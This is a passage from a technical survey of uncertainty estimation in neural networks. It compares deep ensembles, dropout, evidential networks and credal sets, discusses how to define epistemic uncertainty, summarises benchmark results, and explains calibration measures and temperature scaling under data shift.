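Fort and colleagues then compared separate training with methods that use less compute by deriving varied networks from a single trained one. These methods included applying dropout, moving the weights in random directions, and drawing new weights from a Gaussian fitted to the last stages of training. Any damaged network disagrees with the original simply by making more mistakes, so they plotted disagreement against accuracy. The derived networks were either accurate and nearly identical to the original, or different and less accurate. Separately trained networks were both different and accurate, and their advantage was larger with harder datasets and stronger networks.

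On unfamiliar inputs, separately trained networks also disagreed more than the other sets did. Fort and colleagues showed house numbers to CIFAR-10 networks and used a measure of disagreement proportional to the mutual information. It was 0.384 for separately trained networks, 0.153 for networks from one training run, 0.155 for random directions, and 0.087 and 0.034 for two kinds of Gaussian. These figures may explain why ensembles do better than dropout and similar methods, since averaging reduces overconfidence only if the networks are confident about different things.

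The loss rises steeply along a straight line from one solution to another, but earlier work found curved paths between solutions along which it stays low, and Fort and colleagues confirmed this. The common description of the solutions as separate valleys with high ground between them leaves out these paths. The predictions change along such a path even though the loss does not. That the networks are different functions that fit the data equally well therefore matters more than whether a ridge separates them. The posterior predictive distribution is supposed to average over such functions.

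### Whether an ensemble is a Bayesian average

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one setting of the weights is correct and averages only because the data have not yet identified it. An ensemble combines its members because the combination can be better than any one of them, which helps when no single network is correct.

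According to Gillis and Trappenberg, Wilson and Izmailov took the opposite view in 2020. They argued that a deep ensemble is an approximate Bayesian average, and that it works because its members come from different regions of high posterior probability. The integral in the posterior predictive distribution averages functions, so with only five samples, it makes sense to choose functions that differ. Monte Carlo dropout may have a more formal derivation, but most of a hundred dropout masks give nearly the same function. To support their view, Wilson and Izmailov took a method that fits a Gaussian around one trained network, applied it to several separately trained networks, and found that this closed much of the gap to deep ensembles.

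By this argument, ensembles can come closer to the right average than dropout does, but it doesn't follow that their disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty correctly. An ensemble weights all its members equally, whatever their posterior probability, and uses no prior. In an ensemble of the one-weight networks described earlier, every member would have θ = 10 after a single observation of 10. The standard deviation among them would be 0, whereas that of the exact posterior is 4.5. The ensemble is therefore too certain, whereas dropout's error in this example is to remain too uncertain after many observations. Copying every training example would not change the ensemble's solutions, so the ensemble also fails the test that Osband and colleagues set for dropout.

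Osband and colleagues give an example from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. If the program has not yet found any reward, every network in its ensemble may learn to predict zero reward everywhere, even in places the program has never visited. The networks then agree because they generalise in the same way, not because they have evidence about those places, and nothing prompts the program to explore.

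Their remedy is to give each member k its own random network p_k, which stays fixed during training. The member's prediction is f_k(x) + p_k(x), and training adjusts only f_k. Where there are data, f_k learns to cancel p_k, so the members agree. Elsewhere, training doesn't force this cancellation, so the random networks keep the members' predictions different. The members also train on slightly different versions of the data, for example with random noise added to the outcomes. Osband and colleagues prove that this method produces exact samples from the posterior for linear models with Gaussian noise, but there is no such proof for deep networks. In the one-weight example, the networks would vary with the correct standard deviation, 4.5 after one observation and 0.5 after a hundred.

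Gillis and Trappenberg describe anchored ensembles (Pearce et al., 2020), which pull each member's weights towards a different random draw from the prior. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) puts the prior on the process that generates the data instead of on the network's weights. As the influence of this prior falls to zero, the method becomes the older Bayesian bootstrap, which gives the training examples random weights.

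### One larger network instead of five

Part of an ensemble's advantage may have little to do with disagreement. In the ImageNet results above, adding networks improved both accuracy and likelihood, and a more accurate classifier tends to give better confidence estimates anyway. A fair comparison would use a single network that is as accurate as the ensemble, which usually means a larger one. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe et al., 2022) made this comparison and found that one larger network can match an ensemble.

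The result is less surprising given that an ensemble of five networks is nearly the same as one wide network split into five unconnected parts whose outputs are averaged. The question is whether keeping the parts separate during training lets them learn anything that a connected network of similar size could not.

Calibration also reduces the apparent advantage of ensembles, according to two papers cited by Gillis and Trappenberg. Ashukha and colleagues (2020) found that common measures of uncertainty on familiar data overstate the gains from ensembling unless each method is first calibrated. Rahaman and Thiery (2021) found that the advantage was smaller once the individual members were well calibrated.

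In their paper on *probly*, a software package for uncertainty estimation, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many methods on ImageNet, all using a ResNet-50. A single network was highly competitive at declining inputs that the classifier was likely to get wrong, but deep ensembles were clearly better at detecting far-OOD images. This suggests that disagreement is more useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs than for predicting errors. The benchmark doesn't refute Abe and colleagues, because it compares an ensemble of five networks with a single network the size of one member, not with a larger network.

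A larger single network may match an ensemble's total uncertainty, but it produces only one set of probabilities, so it cannot separate that uncertainty into expected entropy and mutual information. This separation, if it is reliable, is a reason to prefer the ensemble when the goal is to find out whether more data would help.

### Cheaper substitutes

Researchers have tried many ways to get the benefits of an ensemble without paying for one. BatchEnsemble, from 2020, is among the most economical. All members share one weight matrix W for each layer, and member m multiplies its entries by those of a simple matrix built from two short lists of numbers, r_m and s_m:

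W_m = W ⊙ (r_m s_mᵀ),

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each new member adds 2,000 numbers instead of a million. But Gillis and Trappenberg report that Zamyatin and colleagues (2026) found the members to be nearly identical as functions, and poor at OOD detection. The individual factors are small compared with the shared weights, and the shared weights receive most of the training signal.

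Snapshot ensembles repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate during one training run, saving a version of the network after each cycle. These versions also tend to stay close together, as expected from Fort and colleagues' results. Other designs share the early layers and train several copies of the later ones, or share everything except the last layer. Sharing more of the network reduces computation but also makes the members disagree less.

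The problem may not be limited to deliberate sharing. Gillis and Trappenberg also describe work by Kirsch (2025) on large models, where disagreement between nominally independent members can collapse, so that an ensemble behaves as if it had far fewer members. If this holds widely, mutual information could become less informative as networks grow, even for people who have the resources to train several networks.

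Some substitutes measure distance instead of disagreement, as the Mahalanobis score does. The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, or SNGP, limits how much each layer can stretch or squeeze the differences between inputs, so that inputs far from the training data also have features far from the training features. Its last layer becomes less certain as that distance grows. Gillis and Trappenberg rate its calibration and OOD detection as equal to a deep ensemble's, with close to the resources of one network. Deep deterministic uncertainty, from 2023, fits Gaussians to the features of a similarly constrained network. It measures epistemic uncertainty by the density of the features and aleatoric uncertainty by the entropy of the softmax output.

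A third option leaves a trained network as it is and applies the Bayesian calculation only to its last layer, which is small enough to make this practical. Kristiadi and colleagues showed in 2020 that even this reduces the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from the training data. But this approach treats the features computed by the earlier layers as certain. If the network never learned features that distinguish a fox from a dog, uncertainty about how to weight its existing features won't reveal the difference. Methods based on feature distance have the same limitation, and Postels and colleagues (2022) found that the reliability of these methods also varies with the network's design and training.

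## What epistemic uncertainty scores measure

Ensembles, dropout, feature distances and Bayesian last layers all produce scores that researchers call epistemic uncertainty. But researchers disagree about what a correct score would be, and no dataset provides correct scores to compare them against.

Kendall and Gal gave the most cited definition in 2017: "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". In practice, people usually combine it with two more assumptions:

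1. Epistemic uncertainty is the part of the doubt that more training data would remove, and aleatoric uncertainty is the rest.
2. Mutual information, the epistemic term in the split of the entropy, measures this part.
3. Disagreement among the members of an ensemble is a good estimate of the mutual information.

All three have met with objections.

### Doubt that more of the same data cannot remove

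Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty and mutual information contradict each other. The proof uses two kinds of input, A and B, and a hidden coin toss made before any data arrive. Every B input is labeled with the result of that toss, while each A input is labeled with a fresh, independent toss. The training set contains only A inputs, and the model has to predict the label of a B input.

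The best prediction is 50% for each label, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Knowing the hidden toss would remove all uncertainty about the label, so the aleatoric part is zero and the mutual information is the full 0.693 nats. More labelled A inputs never reduce it, because their labels carry no information about the hidden toss, but one labelled B input reduces it to zero. All of this uncertainty is therefore epistemic when measured by mutual information, but aleatoric under the usual definition, even though a single observation removes it.

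A dog whose breed is missing from the training set can raise the same problem. If the source of the photographs never includes that breed, more photographs from the same source may not settle how to classify the dog, but a few labelled pictures of the breed would.

The contradiction is exact only if the training source never produces B inputs. If it sometimes does, enough data will remove the doubt, though the amount needed may be large. In a version where the labels of B inputs match the hidden toss 90% of the time, the mutual information starts at 0.368, and ten labelled B inputs bring it below 0.01. But if only one training input in 10,000 is a B input, at least a quarter of the initial value remains until the training set has about 7,800 examples.

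A defender of the definition can reply that "reducible" means reducible in principle, by some suitable data. Young accepts that this avoids the contradiction, but points out that the definition then depends on which data one can collect. Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts: aleatoric uncertainty, uncertainty that more data from the same source would remove, and uncertainty that only data from a different source would remove.

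The defender seems right about the definition but doesn't answer Young's practical complaint. Many systems respond to a high epistemic score by collecting more of their usual data, and researchers often validate a score by showing that it falls as the training set grows. Both practices rely on the stricter definition. A hospital cannot determine from a single score whether it needs more scans of the usual kind or scans from somewhere else.

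Parts of this argument appeared in earlier work. Young credits Baan and colleagues (2023) with observing that the source of uncertainty and its reducibility are separate questions. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 blog post by Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci for the machine-learning conference ICLR, informally works through paradoxes of reducibility.

New data can even raise the mutual information. Suppose the hidden toss and the label are independent fair coin tosses, and a sensor reports whether they match. Before the report, knowing the hidden toss would not help predict the label, so the mutual information is zero. After the report, knowing the hidden toss would determine the label, so the mutual information is 0.693 nats. The total uncertainty about the label is 0.693 nats both times, but the report shifts all of it from aleatoric to epistemic. The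 split therefore depends on which unknown quantity the model is supposed to learn and on what else is known.

### How mutual information behaves

Other critics question whether mutual information is a sensible measure at all. According to Hofman and colleagues, Wimmer and colleagues showed in 2023 that it lacks several properties expected of a principled split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A few calculations for networks that classify cats and dogs illustrate the problem. The last column gives an alternative measure, the variance of the predicted probabilities summed over both classes.

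| Dog probabilities from the networks | Mutual information | Summed variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 and 1.0 | 0.075 | 0.02 |
| Every value from 0 to 1 equally often | 0.193 | 0.17 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.693 | 0.50 |

In the top two rows, the networks differ by 20 percentage points, but the mutual information is almost four times as high in the second row. This is defensible if one cares about the logarithmic score, which penalizes errors near 0 and 1 severely. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* that mutual information gives the expected reduction in logarithmic loss, while variance gives the expected reduction in squared error. The right measure therefore depends on how one scores predictions.

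Both measures give the fourth row a higher value than the third. That ordering is right if epistemic uncertainty means disagreement. If it means ignorance, the third row should be higher, because its data have ruled out no probabilities, while the data in the fourth row have ruled out every probability except 0 and 1.

### What the disagreement of an ensemble depends on

Even if mutual information is the right target, an ensemble may estimate it badly. Young trained sets of eight small networks on many simulated problems, each with its own hidden toss, using the version in which the correct mutual information is 0.368. The networks' disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because the best forecast without knowing the toss is 50% and every network learned to give it. A calibration check would not reveal the problem, since 50% is the correct probability.

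Ordinary deep ensembles train on a single dataset, so this result doesn't apply to them directly. Young's other theorem is closer to that case and concerns linear models with more weights than training examples, whose starting weights are random with standard deviation α. After training, the variance of the ensemble's predictions at an input x is α²·g(x), where g(x) measures how much of x lies in directions that the training data do not cover. The exact posterior variance is τ²·g(x), where τ is the standard deviation of the prior. Doubling α therefore quadruples the ensemble's variance on the same data.

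Young concludes that disagreement follows the training procedure rather than the epistemic uncertainty. For the linear model, this is true of the amount of disagreement but not of the ranking, because g(x) appears in both formulas and the ensemble orders inputs exactly as the posterior would. A detector needs only the order, so an ensemble can be a good detector even if it is useless for measuring how much uncertainty there is. For deep networks, the ensemble is not guaranteed to rank inputs as the posterior would.

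### Evidential networks

Evidential networks are designed to estimate both kinds of uncertainty in a single pass. For each input, the network outputs one positive number per class, α₁ to α_K, which define a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities. If S is the sum of these numbers, the predicted probability of class k is α_k/S. The epistemic score, called vacuity, is K/S. A network that classifies cats and dogs might output 1 and 1 for a fox, which gives 50% for each class and a vacuity of 1. For a dog photographed in near-darkness, it might output 50 and 50, which also gives 50% for each class but a vacuity of 0.02.

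The training labels don't determine S, since the label "dog" has a probability of 50% under both of these outputs. A common loss for evidential networks is the expected squared error, which equals the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the Dirichlet distribution. The variance shrinks as S grows, so this loss favours a large S for every training image. A penalty term pulls S back down, but the user chooses its strength, so the vacuity depends on that choice as well as on the data. Young also cites a 2022 proof by Bengs and colleagues that minimising a loss does not encourage faithful uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

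Posterior networks, a later variant, estimate the density of the training features for each class and increase S with that density. Inputs far from all the training data should then get high vacuity if the density estimate is good.

For networks that predict a quantity, the usual evidential method also outputs a number ν, which acts like a count of observations. The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν. Gruich, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* that these numbers are useful in practice. They correct each prediction for a molecule using the measured values of similar training molecules, its neighbours. In the simplest version, P is the epistemic variance and R is the assumed noise of a neighbour's value, which is larger for less similar molecules. The prediction moves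 a fraction P/(P + R) of the way towards that value, and P shrinks by the same fraction. If P and R are both 1, the prediction moves halfway and P falls to 0.5.

The best version reduced the prediction error on 14 of 16 datasets, with a median reduction of 19.4%. This shows that evidential uncertainty can be useful, but it is weak evidence that the scores measure ignorance. Much of the gain came from changing how many neighbours were used and how they were chosen. On BACE, a dataset about blocking an enzyme, the error fell by 6.9% with five neighbours chosen for similar structure, and by 38.9% with 50 chosen by a model of which structural differences matter. The BACE test molecules were also a random sample, so many probably had close relatives in the training set. The result doesn't show whether the epistemic score rises for new kinds of molecule. P also shrinks with every neighbour used,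 even if the neighbour's value contradicts the prediction. The formula has this reduction in uncertainty built in, so it can't be used to test whether more data reduce epistemic uncertainty.

### Credal sets

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that the model treats as plausible. If three networks give dog probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the simplest credal set contains every probability from 0.6 to 0.9. Unlike a Dirichlet distribution, this set does not indicate which values are more likely. The full range from 0 to 1 represents complete ignorance.

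One way to choose the set of models is to include every model whose likelihood on the training data is at least a chosen fraction of the best model's. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr et al., 2026) applies this idea to a single trained network without retraining it. The method raises or lowers the logit of one class by the same amount for all inputs until the training likelihood falls to the chosen fraction. The range of resulting probabilities is the interval for that class. But because the shift is the same for every input, a fox that the network classifies as a dog with near-certainty also gets a narrow interval.

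In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) instead make the set depend on nearby evidence, which they measure by adding up the training examples around the input, giving more weight to those with closer features. The set contains all distributions within a certain KL divergence of the local class frequencies. This limit is inversely proportional to the evidence, so with almost no evidence the set includes nearly every distribution.

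Reducing a set of probability distributions to a single number again requires choosing a measure. A popular choice is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest. With two classes, this measure gives 0.693 nats both when the probability of one class ranges from 0.5 to 1 and when it ranges from 0 to 1, although the first range excludes half of the possibilities.

### Why there is no ground truth

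Each view of epistemic uncertainty implies a different test of a correct score.

| View of epistemic uncertainty | A score or set is correct if |
|---|---|
| Doubt that more data would remove | it falls to zero as the training set grows |
| Missing information about the true model | it equals the mutual information under the exact posterior |
| Young's three-part division | it separates what more of the same data would remove from what only other data would |
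| A set of plausible probabilities | the set contains the true probabilities and is as small as possible |

Epistemic uncertainty depends on the model and its training data, so the same picture of a fox can have high uncertainty for one network and low uncertainty for another. This means no dataset can supply the correct score. The exact posterior would give the correct score for a chosen prior, but nobody can compute it for a large network.

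Aleatoric uncertainty is easier to check than epistemic uncertainty because many people can label the same picture. CIFAR-10H provides about 51 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and the share of labels each class receives approximates its true probability for that image. The gap between these shares and a network's prediction measures the network's error, not its uncertainty, since a network can be wrong even when its uncertainty score is low.

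Researchers test epistemic uncertainty scores on stand-in tasks such as OOD detection, selective prediction and active learning. In selective prediction, rejecting the most uncertain inputs should raise accuracy on the rest. In active learning, a program uses the score to choose which examples people should label next, and with a good score it should choose those that improve the model most. A score can do well on any of these tasks without correctly measuring epistemic uncertainty.

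### The probly benchmark

The widest recent comparison is the probly benchmark, which Hofman and colleagues published in November 2026. It tested 23 methods on selective prediction and OOD detection, mostly with the settings from each method's original paper. It used a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The ensembles had ten members, dropout used 100 passes, and each result is an average over three runs.

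For selective prediction, the benchmark ranks images by total uncertainty and reports roughly the average accuracy as the share of rejected images rises from 0 to 100%. For OOD detection, it ranks them by epistemic uncertainty and reports the AUROC. The far-OOD images for ImageNet show textures, plants and animals.

| Method | ImageNet, selective prediction | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD |
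|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| Deep deterministic uncertainty | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.912 | 0.751 | 0.761 | 0.875 | 0.905 |
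| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal set from the same ensemble | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Evidential network | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| Posterior network | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |

In selective prediction on ImageNet, the single network was only 0.008 behind the ensemble and ahead of most other methods. On CIFAR-10, the single network scored 0.993 and the ensemble 0.997. For ImageNet, the ensemble was clearly ahead on far-OOD images but only slightly ahead on near-OOD ones. The near-OOD result may understate what ensembles can do, because the ImageNet members all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through the randomness of further training. On CIFAR-10, where the members had different starting weights, the ensemble was clearly ahead on near-OOD images too.

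Success at OOD detection is weak evidence that a score measures epistemic uncertainty. Temperature scaling only divides a single network's logits by a constant, so it adds no information about what the network does not know. Yet on ImageNet it beat the ensemble at detecting near-OOD images, and it closed more than half of the gap between the single network and the ensemble on far-OOD images.

Evidential methods did poorly on ImageNet in both tasks, and the posterior network was barely better than chance at OOD detection. Results on CIFAR-10 were more mixed. The basic evidential network beat dropout on near-OOD images, but a successor of the posterior network had an AUROC of 0.256 on near-OOD and 0.220 on far-OOD images, so it usually gave unfamiliar images lower epistemic uncertainty than familiar ones. This successor was also by far the worst at selective prediction on CIFAR-10, so its training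 may have gone wrong.

Sharing most of the network can also make epistemic uncertainty scores useless for detecting OOD images. An ensemble whose members differed only in the last layer had an AUROC of 0.50 on CIFAR-10 for both kinds of OOD image, no better than chance. The credal method that shifts the logits of one network reached only 0.62 and 0.60.

Hofman and colleagues recommend deep ensembles for users who need one method for every task, and deep deterministic uncertainty for those who can train only one network. An ImageNet ensemble took about 25 hours to train, and a single network took three. The second recommendation is doubtful for near-OOD images from ImageNet, where deep deterministic uncertainty did much worse than an ordinary network.

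### The same networks with different formulas

The credal set in the table uses the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble, so the change of formula alone raised the far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.928 to 0.952. Changing the formula can also make detection worse. Hofman and colleagues tried a version of the epistemic score based on the zero-one loss, which counts only whether the top class is right. This score is zero whenever all members choose the same class, however much their probabilities differ. With CIFAR-100 images as the OOD inputs for CIFAR-10 networks, it lowered the ensemble's AUROC from 0.901 to 0.799 and dropout's from 0.838 to 0.608. The ensemble's selective prediction hardly changed.

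Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison with six kinds of model and six measures, three for credal sets and three for collections of predictions. Mutual information did not have the best average in any of their main tests. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were shown house numbers, its average AUROC was 0.766, against 0.830 for a credal measure based on how many classes the set leaves open. But that measure is impractical for ImageNet because it considers every subset of the classes. The difference between the highest and lowest entropy beat mutual information on house numbers but was the worst measure on pictures of ships, so the ranking of the measures depends on the data.

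### Choosing what to label next

Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the uncertainty that more data would remove, so a score that measures it should identify useful data. Active learning comes closest to testing this. Hofman and colleagues repeatedly trained a model, used its uncertainty scores to select more examples to label, and averaged its accuracy over the rounds. Their simple baseline was margin sampling, which picks the inputs with the smallest gap between a single network's top two probabilities.

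| Choice of examples | Letter recognition | Synthetic table of numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, random | 0.934 | 0.875 | 0.794 |
| Single network, margin | 0.959 | 0.890 | 0.815 |
| Deep ensemble, epistemic | 0.960 | 0.783 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble, total | 0.959 | 0.857 | 0.843 |
| Dropout, epistemic | 0.962 | 0.655 | 0.817 |
| Dropout, total | 0.963 | 0.822 | 0.817 |

On the synthetic data, choosing examples to label by epistemic uncertainty was much worse than choosing them at random. Total uncertainty did better, perhaps because aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where labels are informative. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble with randomly chosen examples matched the single network with margin sampling, so much of the ensemble's advantage came from being a better classifier. Hofman and colleagues suggest that the poor results may come from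 the estimates of epistemic uncertainty rather than from the principle of choosing by it.

In a simulation of loan applications arriving one at a time, the scores behaved more as the definition predicts. When the type of applicant changed suddenly, the epistemic uncertainty of a set of ten decision trees rose briefly and then fell as the trees learned from the new cases. When the change was gradual, the uncertainty stayed almost the same.

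### Checking sets against human votes

Credal sets can be tested more directly, by checking whether they contain the class probabilities estimated from human votes. For microscope images of mouse bone, sets built from ten networks contained these probabilities for only 3% of the images. The test is strict because the vote shares are rough estimates, based on about 15 votes per image. On a small collection of MRI scans, one method reached 83%, but its intervals were on average 67 percentage points wide.

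Hofman and colleagues also tested conformal prediction, which outputs a set of classes instead of a set of probabilities. It uses held-out labelled data to choose sets that contain the right class with a given frequency, here 90%, as long as new inputs come from the same source. On the mouse-bone images, the simplest version met this target with sets averaging 1.46 of the three classes. But the guarantee is an average over all images, and the set covered at least 90% of the human votes for only 74% of them. A version with larger sets, averaging 1.82 classes, raised this to 79%. Conformal sets do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, so a large set may mean either that the image is ambiguous or that the model has learned too little.

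## Calibration and how it degrades when data shift

Anyone with labelled test data can check a classifier's calibration by comparing its confidence with how often its answers are right. Epistemic uncertainty can't be checked this way because there is no known correct value for a given photograph. Calibration matters when people act on the confidence. If a hospital lets a network handle every scan on which its confidence is at least 90% and sends the rest to a doctor, the hospital relies on calibration to keep the error rate of the automatic answers at or below 10%.

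### Measuring calibration

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence p, a share p of the answers it gives with that confidence are correct:

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p,

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the correct class and P̂ the probability given to the predicted class. A test set rarely contains many answers with exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort the answers into bins, such as 90–100%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

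ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|,

where |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total.

Suppose a network classifies 100 pictures. It gives 60 answers with 95% confidence, of which 54 (90%) are right, and 40 answers with 70% confidence, of which 24 (60%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.10. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the share of answers in each group, so it is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

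The Brier score, which dates from 1950, compares the whole list of probabilities with the correct answer. For one picture it is

Σ_c (p_c − y_c)²,

where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A perfect prediction scores 0 and a fully confident wrong one scores 2. (Some papers divide by the number of classes.) The table compares the network with a version whose confidence has been corrected to 90% and 60%, and with a program that ignores the picture and always answers "dog, 60%".

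| Predictor | Accuracy | ECE | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 78% | 0.07 | 0.311 |
| Network with corrected confidence | 78% | 0 | 0.300 |
| Always "dog, 60%" | 60% | 0 | 0.480 |

The program in the last row is perfectly calibrated, because 60% of the pictures do show dogs, but it cannot tell one picture from another. The Brier score penalizes this because it is a proper scoring rule. It equals reliability − resolution + uncertainty, where reliability measures miscalibration, resolution measures how well the predictions separate pictures with different outcomes, and uncertainty depends only on how common each class is. The constant program has zero reliability error but also zero resolution, so its score equals the uncertainty term, 0.48. Correcting the network's confidence improves its score by only 0.011, since most of its advantage over the constant program comes from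 resolution. The Brier score can therefore get worse under shift merely because accuracy falls, so it is best read alongside the ECE.

The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose half of a network's answers have 90% confidence and half have 70%, and 80% of each half are right. With separate bins the ECE is 0.10, but with a single bin the two errors cancel and it is 0. Very small bins inflate the ECE instead. If a bin holds ten answers with 80% confidence from a perfectly calibrated network, the measured accuracy will differ from 80% by about 10 percentage points on average, by chance alone. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) showed that this upward bias is smaller for more accurate networks. Within one family of networks, the number of bins determined whether the more accurate members looked better or worse calibrated than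 the others. Small differences in ECE between papers therefore mean little.

### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) found that neural networks choosing between two classes were typically well calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that this was no longer true. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer ResNet was more accurate than a five-layer network of a 1990s design, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for the older design. The ResNet's average confidence was far above its accuracy. Most of the other networks they tested, on images and on text, had an ECE between 4% and 10%.

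Guo and colleagues then varied the design and training of their networks one feature at a time. Calibration got worse with more layers, wider layers, batch normalisation (a step that rescales the values inside a network to make training easier) and less weight decay. They offer a plausible mechanism, without claiming that these features are the causes. Once a large network classifies nearly every training picture correctly, it can still lower its logarithmic loss by becoming more confident. Raising its confidence in a correct answer from 90% to 99% cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. On new pictures, where some answers are wrong, the extra confidence is unjustified. In the last stage of one training run on CIFAR-100, the error rate on test pictures fell from 29% to 27% but the loss rose, because the network got worse at estimating its chance of being right.

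Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number T before the softmax, as ODIN does, but chooses T to make the probabilities accurate:

1. Train the network as usual and hold back some labelled data.
2. Compute the logits for the held-back data.
3. Choose the T that gives the lowest average loss on these data.
4. Use the same T for every later input.

With logits of 4 for dog and 0 for cat, the network's confidence is 98%. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 gives 2 and 0, and the confidence falls to 88%. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

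Temperature scaling cut the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and a 152-layer ResNet's ECE on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. More flexible corrections did no better. One that fits a matrix of numbers overfitted the held-out data and raised the CIFAR-100 ResNet's ECE to 25.5%. Another, which fits a separate factor for each class, produced nearly the same factor for every class. The networks' overconfidence on familiar data was evidently quite uniform, so a single number could remove most of it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a practical guide, still calls temperature scaling the simplest and most effective correction for a trained network.

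The weakness is in step 4. Suppose that, after scaling, a network has an average confidence of 90% on sharp photographs and gets 90% of them right. On blurred photographs, its accuracy falls to 60% but its average confidence falls only to 80%. The network is therefore overconfident by 20 percentage points on blurred photographs, and testing it on any number of sharp held-back photographs would not have revealed this.

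### The 2019 comparison

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured how serious this weakness is and whether other methods share it. They compared seven methods:

- a plain network, using its softmax probabilities as they are
- the same network with temperature scaling
- Monte Carlo dropout
- a deep ensemble of ten networks
- stochastic variational inference (SVI), which learns a Gaussian distribution for each weight instead of a single value
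- dropout in the last layer only
- SVI in the last layer only

For images, they trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. They tested each on 80 altered versions of its test set, made by applying 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five intensities. The correct labels stay the same, so this is covariate shift. With an ideal method, confidence would fall at the same rate as accuracy, and ECE would stay low.

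The table gives the median ECE across the altered versions of the data and the 75th percentile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded. The last column is for data on online advertisements, described below. Full SVI was too difficult to train on ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th | Advertising, 75th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.135 |
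| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.116 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.141 |
| SVI | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | 0.254 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.136 |
| Last-layer SVI | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 | 0.162 |

Every method's calibration got worse as the corruption grew stronger, but by very different amounts. For the plain CIFAR-10 network, confidence and accuracy were almost 29 percentage points apart at the 75th percentile. Temperature scaling removed about three fifths of the calibration error at the median but less than two fifths at the 75th percentile. On CIFAR-10, dropout was slightly better calibrated than the ensemble at the median but much worse at the 75th percentile, so the ensemble's advantage lay in the severe corruptions. This is probably because averaging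 lowers confidence most where the members disagree, and they disagree more about badly corrupted images, whereas temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every image.

Ovadia and colleagues tested whether the ensemble performed better simply because it was larger. They doubled the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium and strong shifts. This is some evidence against Abe and colleagues' later suggestion that one larger network can replace an ensemble, but it is not strong, because a network with twice the filters is still much smaller than ten networks. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

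The ranking also depends on the measure. On ImageNet, dropout had a much lower 75th-percentile ECE than the plain network, but a slightly worse Brier score (0.922 against 0.914). Its probabilities were better calibrated but less informative. The ensemble was best on both measures, with a Brier score of 0.835.

SVI was the most robust method on handwritten digits that Ovadia and colleagues rotated or moved sideways, although it had the lowest accuracy on the original digits. It did not keep this lead on larger problems, so the small test problems were a poor guide to them. The two last-layer methods need little extra computation, but they were hardly better than the plain network on the CIFAR-10 corruptions, probably because they treat the features from the earlier layers as certain.

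### Text, advertisements and DNA

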